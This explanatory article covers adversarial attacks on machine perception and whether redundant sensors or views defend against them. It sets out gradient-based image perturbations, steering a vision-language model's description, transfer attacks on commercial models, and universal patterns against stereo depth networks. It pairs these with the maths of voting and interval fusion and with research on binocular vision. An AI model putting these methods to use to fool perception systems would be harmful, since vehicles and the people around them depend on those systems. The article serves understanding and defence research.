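# Combining sensors and views to make machine perception harder to fool, and what it costs

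## How machine perception is fooled, and why a second input might help

Machine perception is the use of a computer to turn sensor signals into a description of its surroundings, such as a car 30 metres ahead, a stop sign on the right, or a tank in a photograph. Most current systems use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numerical settings learned from examples. These networks are accurate on ordinary inputs but can fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, or to the scene in front of the sensor, that makes a perception system give a wrong answer.

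One proposed protection is to give the system more than one input, such as a second camera, many altered copies of a single image, or a different kind of sensor. The system then compares or combines the inputs, and may discard one that disagrees with the rest. A claim that this helps can mean that the system copes with accidental faults, that it stops attacks designed without the extra inputs in mind, or that it stops attackers who know about those inputs and plan for them. A system can do the first two and still fail at the third.

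### One altered photograph

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a military tank by at most 5% of its full range, which they say is too little for a person to notice. Granite-Vision, an open model that describes pictures, then described the image as "an ambulance" instead of "a military tank".

In a model of this kind, a vision encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and a language model writes its description from those numbers. The attack targets only the encoder. The attacker computes the embedding of a second picture that shows the desired content, then measures the squared difference between that embedding and the tank picture's. The gradient of this difference gives the direction in which to change each pixel of the tank picture to make the difference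 smaller. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the cycle 50 times.

Steering a model to a chosen description turned out to be much harder than spoiling its description. The team paired 1,000 pictures with random targets, so that a dog in a meadow might have to become a bedside lamp. At the 5% limit the steering attack succeeded 2% of the time against the sturdiest of four open models and 41% of the time against Granite-Vision. When any wrong description would do, the rate was 93% or higher on all four. (Another language model judged whether descriptions matched, so the exact percentages depend somewhat on that judge.)

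The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a picture by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

Their explanation starts with a model that multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then raises the total, which grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. Even if ε is tiny, the total can change a lot, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Real networks are more complicated, but near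 any given image they behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work with the gradient in place of the weights: η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*), where η is the change to the image *x* and *J* is the error that training tries to reduce.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker changes

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and parameters. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and at most see outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Much of the argument over extra inputs depends on whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack. NIST describes a history of published defences that seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

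Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can develop the attack on a different model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used only open models to build altered images, then showed them to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Up to 93% of the attacks succeeded without any earlier queries to the target model. In one demonstration, several commercial models gave the same false description of a single image.

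An attacker can also choose where to intervene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, separates digital attacks, which alter pixel values, from physical attacks, which alter the world that the sensor records. A digital attacker must get access to the data, for instance by intercepting the camera's output before the operating system processes it, while a physical attacker needs only access to the scene. Researchers have used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and black and white stickers to fool road-sign classifiers. Such objects must keep working as distance, angle and light change, which makes them harder to design.

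Of the 29 attacks on visual perception that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box and 14 are physical, so published attacks tend to assume an attacker who knows a great deal about the model. Attackers outside the laboratory may need to know less. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

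In a system with several inputs, how many of them an attack can affect depends on where it enters. An intruder in a vehicle's computer might reach every data stream, while a sticker affects only the sensors that detect paint.

### Camera, LiDAR and radar, and the point where they meet

A camera records a flat image of colour and brightness. It captures lettering and markings in fine detail, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, and image quality drops in the dark. LiDAR measures distance with infrared laser pulses and produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud, which gives precise shape and position but almost no information about colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure range, direction and speed. It keeps working in fog and rain, but at a lower resolution than the other two, according to *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan,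 Islam and Hasan, 2026).

Engineers call each kind of sensing a modality. Sensor fusion combines the data or conclusions of several sensors into one estimate. It is attractive as a defence because modalities differ. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR's point cloud. Laser pulses aimed at the LiDAR can add phantom points to the cloud, but the attacker must still fool the camera.

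Designers can bring the data together at different stages:

- In early fusion the system combines raw or nearly raw data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before any network looks for objects. This requires precise calibration between the sensors and a lot of computing.
- In mid-level fusion each sensor's data first pass through a network of their own, and the system merges the learned features that come out.
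- In late fusion each sensor has its own finished list of detected objects, and a final step reconciles the lists. A simple rule projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set amount.

Some authors classify the merging of intermediate results as early fusion. The choice of stage affects security. Late fusion leaves separate conclusions that a program can compare for conflicts, which is called a consistency check. Early fusion produces a single answer that no longer shows whether the sensors disagreed. Khan and colleagues caution that late fusion can also be attacked, at the step that reconciles the conclusions.

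Using fusion as a defence assumes that the attacker does not, or cannot, corrupt every source at once, as *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains. The reasoning is that if one source stays correct, some fusion algorithm could always rely on it. But the algorithm running in the vehicle may not, because it must work out which source is correct when the sources contradict each other and there is no outside reference. Working out which source to trust is largely a matter of counting how many agree. Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that one source stays correct with a 3D-printed traffic cone whose shape hides it from camera and LiDAR together.

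### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three sensors each report whether there is an obstacle ahead, and an attacker fools each one in 10% of attempts. The system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, exactly two sensors fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sensor. If one cause fools all three together, the error stays at 10%.

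Most real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared failures, and even an occasional shared cause can account for most of the errors. If a common cause fools all three sensors in 5% of attempts, and independent failures bring each sensor's error rate to 10%, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of attempts, mostly because of the common cause. Voting also increases the advantage of whichever side usually wins against a single sensor, so an attacker who fools each sensor independently 90% of the time fools the majority 97.2% of the time.

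Several networks voting on the same image are unlikely to make independent errors. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training data. A vote is somewhat harder to fool when there are more than two possible answers, because two fooled sensors may give different wrong answers and so not form a false majority. To win the vote, the attacker must steer both sensors to the same wrong answer, which in the tank experiment was far harder than making one sensor give a wrong answer.

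With only two sensors there is no majority, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. A cautious rule for a car is to brake if either sensor detects something. To hide an obstacle, an attacker then has to fool both sensors, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts if each is fooled 10% of the time and they fail independently. To make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, the attacker has to fool only one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the chance of hiding a real one rises to 19% and the chance of inventing one falls to 1%. Either rule makes one kind of error less likely than with a single sensor and the other more likely, and phantom braking on a motorway is dangerous as well.

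Two inputs can reveal a disagreement, then, but they can't settle it. If one distance reading is 10 metres and the other is 40, at least one is wrong, and nothing in the two numbers shows which. The system needs a third reading, some knowledge about which sensor is more reliable in the conditions, or a fixed preference like the braking rule. (Animals with two eyes meet a version of this problem, and their brains sometimes suppress one eye's image.)

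### Averages, medians and intervals

Averaging, the obvious way to combine distance readings, lets one false reading distort the result. If three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 10, 11 and 40 metres, the mean is 20.3 metres, almost double the true distance if the two short readings are right. The median, or middle value, is 11. An attacker who controls the third sensor can push the mean as high as they like by raising its reading. A reading of 400 metres, for example, raises the mean to 140.3. The median stays between 10 and 11 whatever the attacker enters, but this protection ends if they control two of the three sensors.

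Real sensors have limited precision, so a range is often a more faithful output than a single number. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, showed how to combine such ranges. Each of *n* sensors returns an interval, and a correct sensor's interval always contains the true value. The designer assumes that at most *f* sensors are wrong, so the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that meet this condition and returns everything between them. The work is mainly sorting, so it takes time proportional to *n* log *n*.

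An example with three sensors and *f* = 1 shows the method's strength and its limit. Suppose the sensors return intervals of 9 to 11, 10 to 13 and 39 to 41 metres. Only values from 10 to 11 lie in two of them, so the fused answer is 10 to 11. The third interval doesn't overlap that answer, so the system can mark the third sensor as faulty. Now suppose the attacker controlling the third sensor returns 12 to 14 instead, which is closer to the other readings. Two regions, 10 to 11 and 12 to 13, lie in two intervals each, so the fused answer stretches from 10 to 13. Either the first sensor or the third is wrong, but in Marzullo's words "we cannot tell which", so the system has no grounds to exclude either. The fused answer still contains the true value, but it is three times as wide as before.

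Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, confirmed with a machine-checked proof that the fused interval always contains the true value as long as no more than *f* sensors are faulty. He also pointed out that the interval can change abruptly. In the example above, its width jumps from one metre to three at the instant the third interval touches the second. Such a jump can pass through the controls and jolt the machinery. An attacker who controls only one sensor can't make the fused interval exclude the true value, but can choose when it widens.

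With two sensors and *f* = 1, the algorithm has to keep every value that lies in at least one interval. Readings of 9 to 11 and 39 to 41 give a fused range of 9 to 41, which is useless because the algorithm still cannot determine which sensor is wrong.

A majority vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to withstand an attacker who controls the output of *f* of them, so it takes three sensors to survive one compromised sensor and five to survive two. With only 2*f*, the attacker can make the *f* compromised sensors return the same false value while the other *f* return the true one. The readings would look the same if the true and false values were swapped, so no rule that relies on counting can tell which value is true. One more uncompromised sensor breaks the tie. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles (2021)* gives the same condition for cars as *N* − 2*q*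 ≥ 1, where *q* of the *N* sensors are under attack. Any group of *N* − *q* sensors then contains at least one uncompromised sensor, so if all the readings in a group are close together, none can be far from an uncompromised reading.

The number of sensors needed to tolerate *f* failures depends on how the sensors fail. If every failure is detectable, as when a dead camera sends no picture, *f* + 1 sensors are enough, because the system can drop the failed ones and use the rest. If a faulty sensor can also return an interval that is far too wide but can't be recognised as such, Marzullo shows that more than 3*f* sensors are needed to keep the fused answer as precise as some correct sensor, which means at least four sensors for one fault. A skilled attacker will avoid detectable failures, so *f* + 1 sensors won't be enough against one.

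### Random faults and chosen attacks

Dirt on a lens and a carefully designed sticker may both spoil a picture, but they are different problems. The weighted-sum model from earlier illustrates the difference. If random noise moves each of an image's *n* pixel values up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel, and their typical total effect grows with the square root of *n*. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical total for an image of 150,528 values is about 388 times the effect of changing one value. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make them all add up, giving a total of 150,528 times that effect. This is about 388 times the typical effect of the noise, even though no pixel value has moved any further.

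Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training a network on noisy images also helps it resist attack. Their network for reading handwritten digits misread 89.4% of adversarial images made with a quick attack. Versions trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack's changes still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9% against the same attack. Good performance on noisy images is therefore poor evidence that a network can resist attack.

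The same caution applies to redundant sensors, though for a slightly different reason. Unlike the 2.8% figure, the 2*f* + 1 rule does not depend on independent failures. It holds even if the *f* bad sensors return the worst values possible, and Marzullo explicitly considers "maliciously" faulty ones. But it does require that no more than *f* sensors fail at the same time. For worn-out parts, an engineer can justify that limit with failure records and by designing the sensors to fail independently. Against an attacker, *f* is a guess about what the attacker can reach. Three identical cameras pointed at one doctored sign may all fail together, so they should be counted as closer to one sensor than to three.

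Timing can also cause a system to collect more bad readings than it can tolerate. Marzullo considers sensors that fail briefly and then recover, and he points out that a system reading them one after another might read each one while it is failing. He therefore requires that at most *f* sensors fail during any window of a certain length, and that the system collect all its readings within one such window. An attacker who can interfere with only one sensor at a time can still exceed the limit of *f* by switching targets faster than the system takes its readings.

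## Two eyes: how the brain combines two views and rejects mismatches

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two eyes, but animals still gain a good deal from having the second one. An animal with overlapping fields of view can lose one eye and still see what is in front of it. Two eyes also detect more, as Read (2021) explains in *Binocular Vision and Stereopsis Across the Animal Kingdom*. If each eye has an independent 50% chance of detecting a faint object, at least one of them detects it 75% of the time. People generally do better than that, probably because the brain adds the two signals before deciding whether anything is there, which cancels some of the noise.

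These benefits concern accidents and noise. The brain also compares the two images to perceive depth, and in doing so it has to deal with inputs that don't match.

### From two images to a distance

Human eyes are about 6 cm apart, so a nearby object appears at a slightly different place in each eye's image. This shift is called disparity. For eyes a distance *I* apart, the lines of sight to an object at distance *Z* meet at an angle of about *I*/*Z* radians, which is 3.4° at one metre and 0.34° at ten metres.

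If ε is the smallest change in this angle that the visual system can detect, the smallest detectable change in distance is about *Z*²ε/*I*. Read conservatively puts ε at 20 arcseconds, or 1/180 of a degree, for people. The smallest detectable change is then 1.6 millimetres for an object one metre away, 16 centimetres at ten metres and 16 metres at a hundred, growing with the square of the distance. Beyond about 600 metres, a person can't distinguish an object's disparity from that of something infinitely far away.

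The geometry works only if the brain has paired the right points. A leaf in the left eye's image may resemble dozens of leaves in the right eye's image, and each pairing implies a different distance. Vision scientists call this the correspondence problem. One common solution compares a small patch of the left image with patches of the right image at a range of shifts and picks the shift with the highest correlation.

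Read distinguishes two kinds of wrong match between the two eyes' images. In a false match, the patches merely resemble each other, and a stricter comparison would expose the error. In a ghost match, the patches are identical but belong to different objects, so no comparison of the patches can expose the error. The larvae of one dragonfly species make ghost matches. They strike at prey straight ahead and within reach, but also at empty space when two identical objects sit farther away, one on each side. The left eye's view of the right-hand object and the right eye's view of the left-hand object together look exactly like one near object in the middle. People shown equivalent images see the two distant objects, because human vision takes the rest of the scene into account and tends to match each point only once.

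### Mismatches as evidence

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond best when the two eyes receive different patterns, which no single object would produce. This is puzzling on the traditional account, in which the brain finds the correct matches between the two views and discards the others. Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, proposed that such neurons supply evidence against wrong depths.

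They built a small neural network to test the idea. They generated left and right views from 100 photographs with known depths, and cut these views into 38,000 pairs of patches, each 30 by 30 pixels. They used 26,600 pairs to train the network and 5,700 to check its progress, and kept the remaining 5,700 for the final test. The network has 28 filters, each with one half for the left image and one for the right. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it and outputs zero if the total is negative. Two output units, one for "near" and one for "far", then take weighted sums of the filter responses, and the larger sum decides the answer. The network classified 99.23% of the test pairs correctly.

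Every filter started with identical left and right halves. After training, only three of the 28 responded to the same pattern at shifted positions. In most of the others, the two halves differed in shape and position, much like the puzzling neurons in V1.

Goncalves and Welchman condensed the method into one formula:

log *L*(δ) = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ · (*W*ᴸ ⋆ *W*ᴿ)ᵢ[δ]

Here *L*(δ) is the likelihood of disparity δ, and *r*ᵢ is the response of filter *i*. The last term is the correlation between the filter's left and right halves when one is shifted by δ. Suppose that for some filter this correlation is +0.8 at a near disparity and −0.6 at a far one. If the filter responds with strength 10, it adds 8 to the score for near and subtracts 6 from the score for far. This subtraction is called proscription. The weights the trained network learned were very close to those given by this rule, with a correlation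 of 0.89.

To test whether the network needed filters that respond to matching features, they removed the seven that came closest to doing so, a quarter of the total. Accuracy did not fall and was 99.97% after the removal. Removing seven filters at random reduced accuracy considerably, and only 3.8% of random removals would be expected to do better than the targeted one.

The account also explains an old finding about random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that look like noise to each eye alone but show depth when a viewer combines them. People judge depth better when the patterns mix bright and dark dots than when all the dots are bright or all are dark. With a mixture, many wrong pairings match a bright dot with a dark one, and each mismatch counts against the wrong depth. The network also did better with mixed dots, by about as much as people do.

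### Reversed contrast, hidden strips and wallpaper

Although the network was trained only on photographs, it classified ordinary dot patterns correctly 99.93% of the time. Goncalves and Welchman then reversed the contrast of one image in each pair, so that every bright dot in one eye corresponded to a dark dot in the other. Accuracy fell to 8.83%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network's output was systematically the opposite depth. This happened because the reversal strongly activated the filters that count against the depicted depth, while the filters that favour it stayed about as active as before.

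Neurons in V1 respond similarly to reversed patterns, with a response that is inverted and weaker than usual. People, however, see almost no depth in these patterns, rather than inverted depth. Read describes how responses to false matches nearly vanish by the later stages of visual processing. The network has no such stages. Anyone able to reverse the contrast of one of its two inputs could have inverted most of its answers on these patterns without calculating a gradient. The filters that cause these errors also make the network so accurate on natural images.

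Some parts of a scene have no correct match. A near object hides a slightly different strip of background from each eye, so only one eye can see some strips along its edges. A method that searches for the best match finds nothing there, yet people use these strips as a clue to depth. When tested on a display with unpaired strips beside a target, the network indicated the same order of depth at the edges that people perceive. Its training images contained very few such strips, because the training set excluded any patch in which more than 5% of the pixels were artificial filling for hidden background.

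In the wallpaper illusion, a pattern of identical vertical stripes allows each stripe to match a neighbour on either side. One set of matches makes the pattern look near and the other makes it look far, and viewers can alternate between the two. The network found no clear depth in such a pattern. A change in the brightness of the background, which settles the matter for people, shifted the network's output in the same direction at the edges. (The authors stress that the network has not reproduced human perception here, only signals on which perception might build. It also learned from a single set of images and a single task.)

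Proscription can rule out a depth only when the two images mismatch there. With repeating patterns such as wallpaper, and with ghost matches, the images can agree perfectly at more than one depth, so proscription can't determine which is correct.

### A chemical test with an unexpected result

If the brain suppresses false matches by inhibition, that inhibition might be detectable in brain chemistry. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and a form of magnetic resonance scanning can estimate its concentration in a block of tissue a couple of centimetres across. *Correlated and Anticorrelated Binocular Disparity Modulate GABA+ and Glutamate/Glutamine Concentrations* (Matuszewski, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports such scans of 18 people who viewed ordinary dot patterns, contrast-reversed patterns and a blank grey screen, for about eight minutes each.

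The team expected reversed patterns to raise the GABA signal in the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects. Instead, the signal fell compared with the blank screen (*p* = 0.027). The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory signals there was higher with reversed patterns than with either the blank screen or ordinary patterns. In the early visual cortex, the GABA signal didn't change. Ordinary patterns raised the excitatory signal there compared with the blank screen, but the difference between ordinary and reversed patterns was only marginal (*p* = 0.071).

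Matuszewski and colleagues suggest that eight minutes of viewing may have worn out an initial inhibitory response, or that unmatched dots look more numerous and so excite the area more. Either explanation might be right, but neither was part of the prediction. The sample was small, with as few as 15 usable participants in some conditions. The experiment suggests that the balance of excitation and inhibition differs between correct and false matches, but it gives little support to the simpler idea that more inhibition cancels the false ones.

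### When the images have nothing in common

Stereo vision works when the two eyes' images are mostly alike. If one eye sees vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones, people usually see one set for a few moments and then the other, rather than a grid. The view keeps switching at irregular intervals for as long as they look. This is called binocular rivalry. Giambattista della Porta described it in 1593, after placing a different book in front of each eye and finding that he could read only one at a time.

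An image in rivalry stays visible for a larger share of the time if it is brighter, moves, or contains more contours, or if the viewer pays attention to it. None of these factors has much to do with whether the image shows the surroundings accurately. If someone fed a false image to one eye, the viewer would see it part of the time, and would see it more of the time if it were brighter or had more contours.

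Timing also affects which image is seen. If one eye views a picture while the other views a blank field, a new picture that suddenly appears in the blank field usually replaces the old one in awareness. This effect is called flash suppression. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from V1 in macaques and found a small but significant trace of the effect both in awake animals and under anaesthesia. At least part of the process therefore seems to run without any conscious choice between the images.

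Suppression can also become habitual. When a young child's eyes point in different directions, the brain commonly prevents double vision by ignoring all or part of one eye's image. The child then loses much of the benefit of a second eye and can develop amblyopia, a lasting weakness of sight in the suppressed eye. Adults who develop the same misalignment usually see double because their brains don't learn to ignore the second image.

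Goncalves and Welchman suggest that rivalry and ordinary depth perception lie on one spectrum and that both involve inhibition. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Weighting cues by their precision

For small disagreements the brain tends to blend the signals. The standard rule weights each cue by the inverse of its variance, so a precise cue counts for more than a noisy one. In 2002 Ernst and Banks found that people who judge an object by sight and touch together come close to this rule. For a visual estimate *x*ᵥ with standard deviation σᵥ and an auditory estimate *x*ₐ with standard deviation σₐ, the combined estimate is

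*x* = (*x*ᵥ/σᵥ² + *x*ₐ/σₐ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₐ²)

and its variance is 1/(1/σᵥ² + 1/σₐ²), which is smaller than either variance alone.

In an experiment reported in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007), people located flashes with a standard deviation of 2.14° and sounds with one of 9.2°. Under the formula, vision therefore gets 95% of the weight and hearing 5%. If the flash appears at 10° to the right and the sound seems to come from straight ahead, the combined estimate is 9.5° to the right. Its standard deviation is 2.08°, hardly better than vision alone. Combining two equally precise cues would help much more. If each had a standard deviation of 2.14°, the combined figure would be 1.51°.

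The rule is the best available if both cues come from the same object and their errors are independent random noise. It does not protect against a cue that is precise but wrong. Someone who controls the flash can shift the estimate by 0.95° for every degree they move it, without limit, because the rule is an average.

### Deciding whether to combine at all

*Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* illustrates the missing step with a pedestrian who hears an engine while looking at a car across the street. Combining sight and sound improves the estimate of the car's position if the noise comes from that car, but is dangerous if it comes from another car the pedestrian hasn't spotted.

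Körding and colleagues modelled this as inference about causes. An ideal observer considers whether the flash and the sound have one cause or two. It computes the probability of each hypothesis from the distance between the signals, their known noise, and a prior belief about how often such signals share a cause. It then makes the best estimate of position under each hypothesis and averages the two estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

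In the experiment, 19 students saw brief flashes and heard bursts of noise at five positions between 10° left and 10° right, and reported both locations by pressing buttons. The model, which had four adjustable parameters, explained 97% of the variance in their responses. A model that always fuses the cues explained only 56% of the variance in how strongly the flash shifted the perceived location of the sound, and a model that never fuses them predicted too small a shift. The students' estimated prior probability of a common cause averaged 28%.

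These averages show how the model responds as the conflict between a sound and a flash grows. In the table, the sound seems to come from straight ahead and the flash from some distance to the right.

| Position of flash | Probability of a common cause | Perceived shift of sound | Shift if always fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.7° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.5° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 19.0° |

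The flash has its greatest effect when it is about 11° from the sound, where it shifts the sound's perceived location by 2.5°. At larger separations the effect shrinks, because a common cause becomes less plausible. A large conflict therefore does little harm, and someone trying to mislead the observer does best with a moderate one. Marzullo's intervals were likewise more vulnerable to a slightly wrong reading than to a wildly wrong one.

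Distance is only one clue to a common cause. Körding and colleagues note that outside the laboratory the prior would also depend on timing and context. Ventriloquists use this by moving a puppet's mouth in time with their own speech, which makes a common cause seem likely and shifts the perceived location of the voice towards the puppet.

A conflicting cue can impair perception even when the observer gives it less weight. Rideaux and Welchman (2018), in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, asked people to judge the slant of a surface from its texture and from binocular disparity, and made texture about twice as reliable as disparity. When the two cues conflicted, people did better than with disparity alone but worse than with texture alone. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that perception moves away from the more reliable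 cue when the conflict is small, returns to it as the conflict grows, and gives way to rivalry when the conflict is extreme.

A model with "what not" units fitted the results for conflicting cues better than the inverse-variance rule did. People with more GABA in a brain region that combines depth cues also handled conflicting cues better (a correlation of 0.75 across 18 people), but had no advantage when the cues agreed. This finding fits the idea that the brain rejects mismatches through inhibition better than the later scanning study does, but it came from comparing people's resting levels, whereas the later study tracked changes during viewing.

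### Deceptions that reach both eyes

In all these studies, "reliable" means precise, or consistent from one trial to the next, but an attacker can produce a signal that is precise and false. None of the experiments tested observers or models against someone searching for inputs that would defeat them, so the good results on depth are little evidence of how hard the system would be to fool on purpose.

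Stereo vision defeats some deceptions. An animal whose markings blend into the background may be invisible to each eye alone but stand out when the brain compares the two images, because its body lies at a different depth from its surroundings. Similarly, a tunnel painted on a wall has the same disparities as the wall, which can reveal that it is flat. This protection weakens with distance. At a hundred metres, a person cannot detect depth differences smaller than about 16 metres.

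Depth does not help when the deception is about what an object is. A doctored road sign is where it appears to be, and the two eyes' images of it match because both show it accurately. Small eye movements, which one defence of image classifiers imitates, only add more views of the same sign.

Someone who controls both images can also falsify depth. A stereoscope does this by showing each eye a flat picture, with disparities between the two that make the viewer see a solid scene. The pictures contain the matches that a real scene would produce, so the brain has no mismatch to reject. Neural networks that compute depth from a pair of cameras also rely on matches between the two images.

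## Stereo cameras under attack

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted a fixed distance apart, usually side by side. Software aligns the two images so that any point in the scene appears on the same row in both. It then measures the disparity *d* of each point in pixels, and the depth *Z* is

*Z* = *f* · *b* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels and *b* is the baseline, the distance between the cameras.

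Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the baseline is 0.5 metres, so *f* · *b* is 350. A car 10 metres away has a disparity of 35 pixels, one at 50 metres has 7, and one at 100 metres has 3.5. If the software computes a disparity that is one pixel too small, it places the first car at 10.3 metres, the second at 58.3 and the third at 140. The depth error grows roughly with the square of the distance. An attacker can therefore cause a large error in a distant object's measured position with a small change in disparity, but would have to change the disparity by 28 pixels to make the car at 10 metres look 50 metres away.

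### How a stereo network computes depth

Stereo networks have to solve the same correspondence problem as the brain, a task known as stereo matching. Usually, the same layers first convert both images into features, lists of numbers that describe each pixel's surroundings. The network then pairs each pixel in the left image with candidates in the right image at a range of disparities, and gives each pair a matching cost. In the simplest designs, this cost is low when the two pixels have similar features.

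Matching costs alone can't determine the disparity at every pixel. A patch of blank sky matches equally well at many disparities, and background that only one camera can see has no correct match. Further layers therefore smooth the costs across the image and fill in doubtful regions, partly from what they learned on training scenes. Finally, the network converts the costs at each pixel into weights that sum to one and returns the weighted average of the candidate disparities.

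This last step allows fractions of a pixel, but because it takes an average, it can return a value to which the network gave no weight. If the network gives half the weight to 7 pixels and half to 35, the result is 21. With the camera above, that is a depth of 16.7 metres, although the two weighted values correspond to 50 and 10 metres.

Much of the research on attacks uses three networks from 2018 to 2020. AANet compares left and right features by computing their correlation, and DeepPruner searches for similar patches. PSMNet stacks the two sets of features without explicitly comparing them, and later layers learn how to make the comparison.

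### Small changes to the two images

Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) showed in *Stereopagnosia* that attacks can fool stereo networks, although there was good reason to expect these networks to resist. A network that estimates depth from one image has to rely on its training, because infinitely many scenes could produce the same photograph. With two images, geometry fixes the depth of any distinctive point that both cameras can see. As the paper pointed out, an attack therefore has to make the network override this evidence.

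The test images were street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset in which LiDAR supplies the true distances. A pixel is wrong by KITTI's standard measure if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. (With the example camera, a 3-pixel error would place a car that is 50 metres away at 35 or 87.5 metres.) The attack applied the gradient method behind the panda example to the left and right images separately. The table gives the share of wrong pixels when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.2% or 2% of its range.

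| Network | Unaltered images | One step, 0.2% | One step, 2% | 40 steps, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% | about 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% | 100% |

Random noise within the same limits left the error almost unchanged. An attack limited to 0.2%, about half the smallest step in an 8-bit image, still spoiled more than a third of PSMNet's output.

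The one-step attack with the smaller limit mostly changed the disparity estimates in areas with little texture, such as sky and foliage, where the network has to infer disparity from context. The 40-step attack with the larger limit also changed the estimates for well-textured surfaces, where plain matching would have worked. Cars and people often kept recognisable outlines in the depth map but appeared at the wrong distance.

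Wong and colleagues also altered only one of the two images. The effect was weaker but still present, so an untouched second image does not by itself protect a stereo network. The network estimates depth from both images together, so it has no separate estimates from each camera to compare.

### One pattern for every scene

Those attacks required a new calculation for every pair of images. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, computed a single pair of faint patterns, one for each camera, that worked on many scenes. For each pair in a set of KITTI images, they adjusted the patterns slightly in the direction that increased the error, then trimmed the result to stay within the limit. They built each pattern by repeating one 64-by-64-pixel tile across the image, so it could not depend on the road always being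 at the bottom and the sky at the top.

At the 2% limit, the patterns raised the share of wrong pixels from 1.47% to 48.43% for AANet, from 1.28% to 52.74% for DeepPruner and from 4.25% to 87.72% for PSMNet. A pattern computed on AANet alone raised the share to 52.66% for DeepPruner and 61.66% for PSMNet. The patterns also transferred to a dataset of computer-generated scenes, tested on networks trained on such scenes. AANet's average disparity error there rose from 1.30 to 9.47 pixels.

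In one breakdown, 73% of sky pixels were wrong, but only 17% of car pixels and 14% of truck pixels. The errors also consistently made the scene look closer. The most common disparity rose from about 2 pixels to about 50, which for the example camera means a change in distance from 175 metres to 7. Such an attack seems more likely to make a car brake unnecessarily than to hide the vehicle ahead. Berger and colleagues suggest that someone could make the pattern into a filter and place it over a lens, but in their experiments they added it digitally.

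They then tried two defences. The first was to train each network further on images containing its own harmful pattern. This cut PSMNet's error under that pattern from 87.72% to 2.96%, but the error rose to 35.75% under an adaptive attack, in which they computed a new pattern against the retrained network. After the same retraining, AANet's error was 3.62% under its original pattern and 25.54% under the adaptive attack, and DeepPruner's was 2.83% and 31.54%.

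The second defence changed the design of the network. An ordinary convolutional layer combines values from a fixed grid of neighbouring positions. A deformable layer learns to move those positions, which may let it avoid values that the attack has corrupted. Replacing 25 layers of PSMNet with deformable ones reduced its error from 87.72% to 52.10%, and adding an explicit matching step reduced it to 39.47%, a total reduction of 55%. The largest reduction Berger and colleagues report is 60.5%. They computed new patterns for each modified network, so these tests were adaptive too. The redesigned network was also more robust to ordinary blur, noise and compression, by about 70% on average.

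This gain is real, but the attack is fairly weak because one pattern has to work on every scene. The image-by-image attack in *Stereopagnosia* made about 87% of AANet's pixels wrong, even though AANet has both deformable layers and explicit matching.

### Keeping the two views consistent

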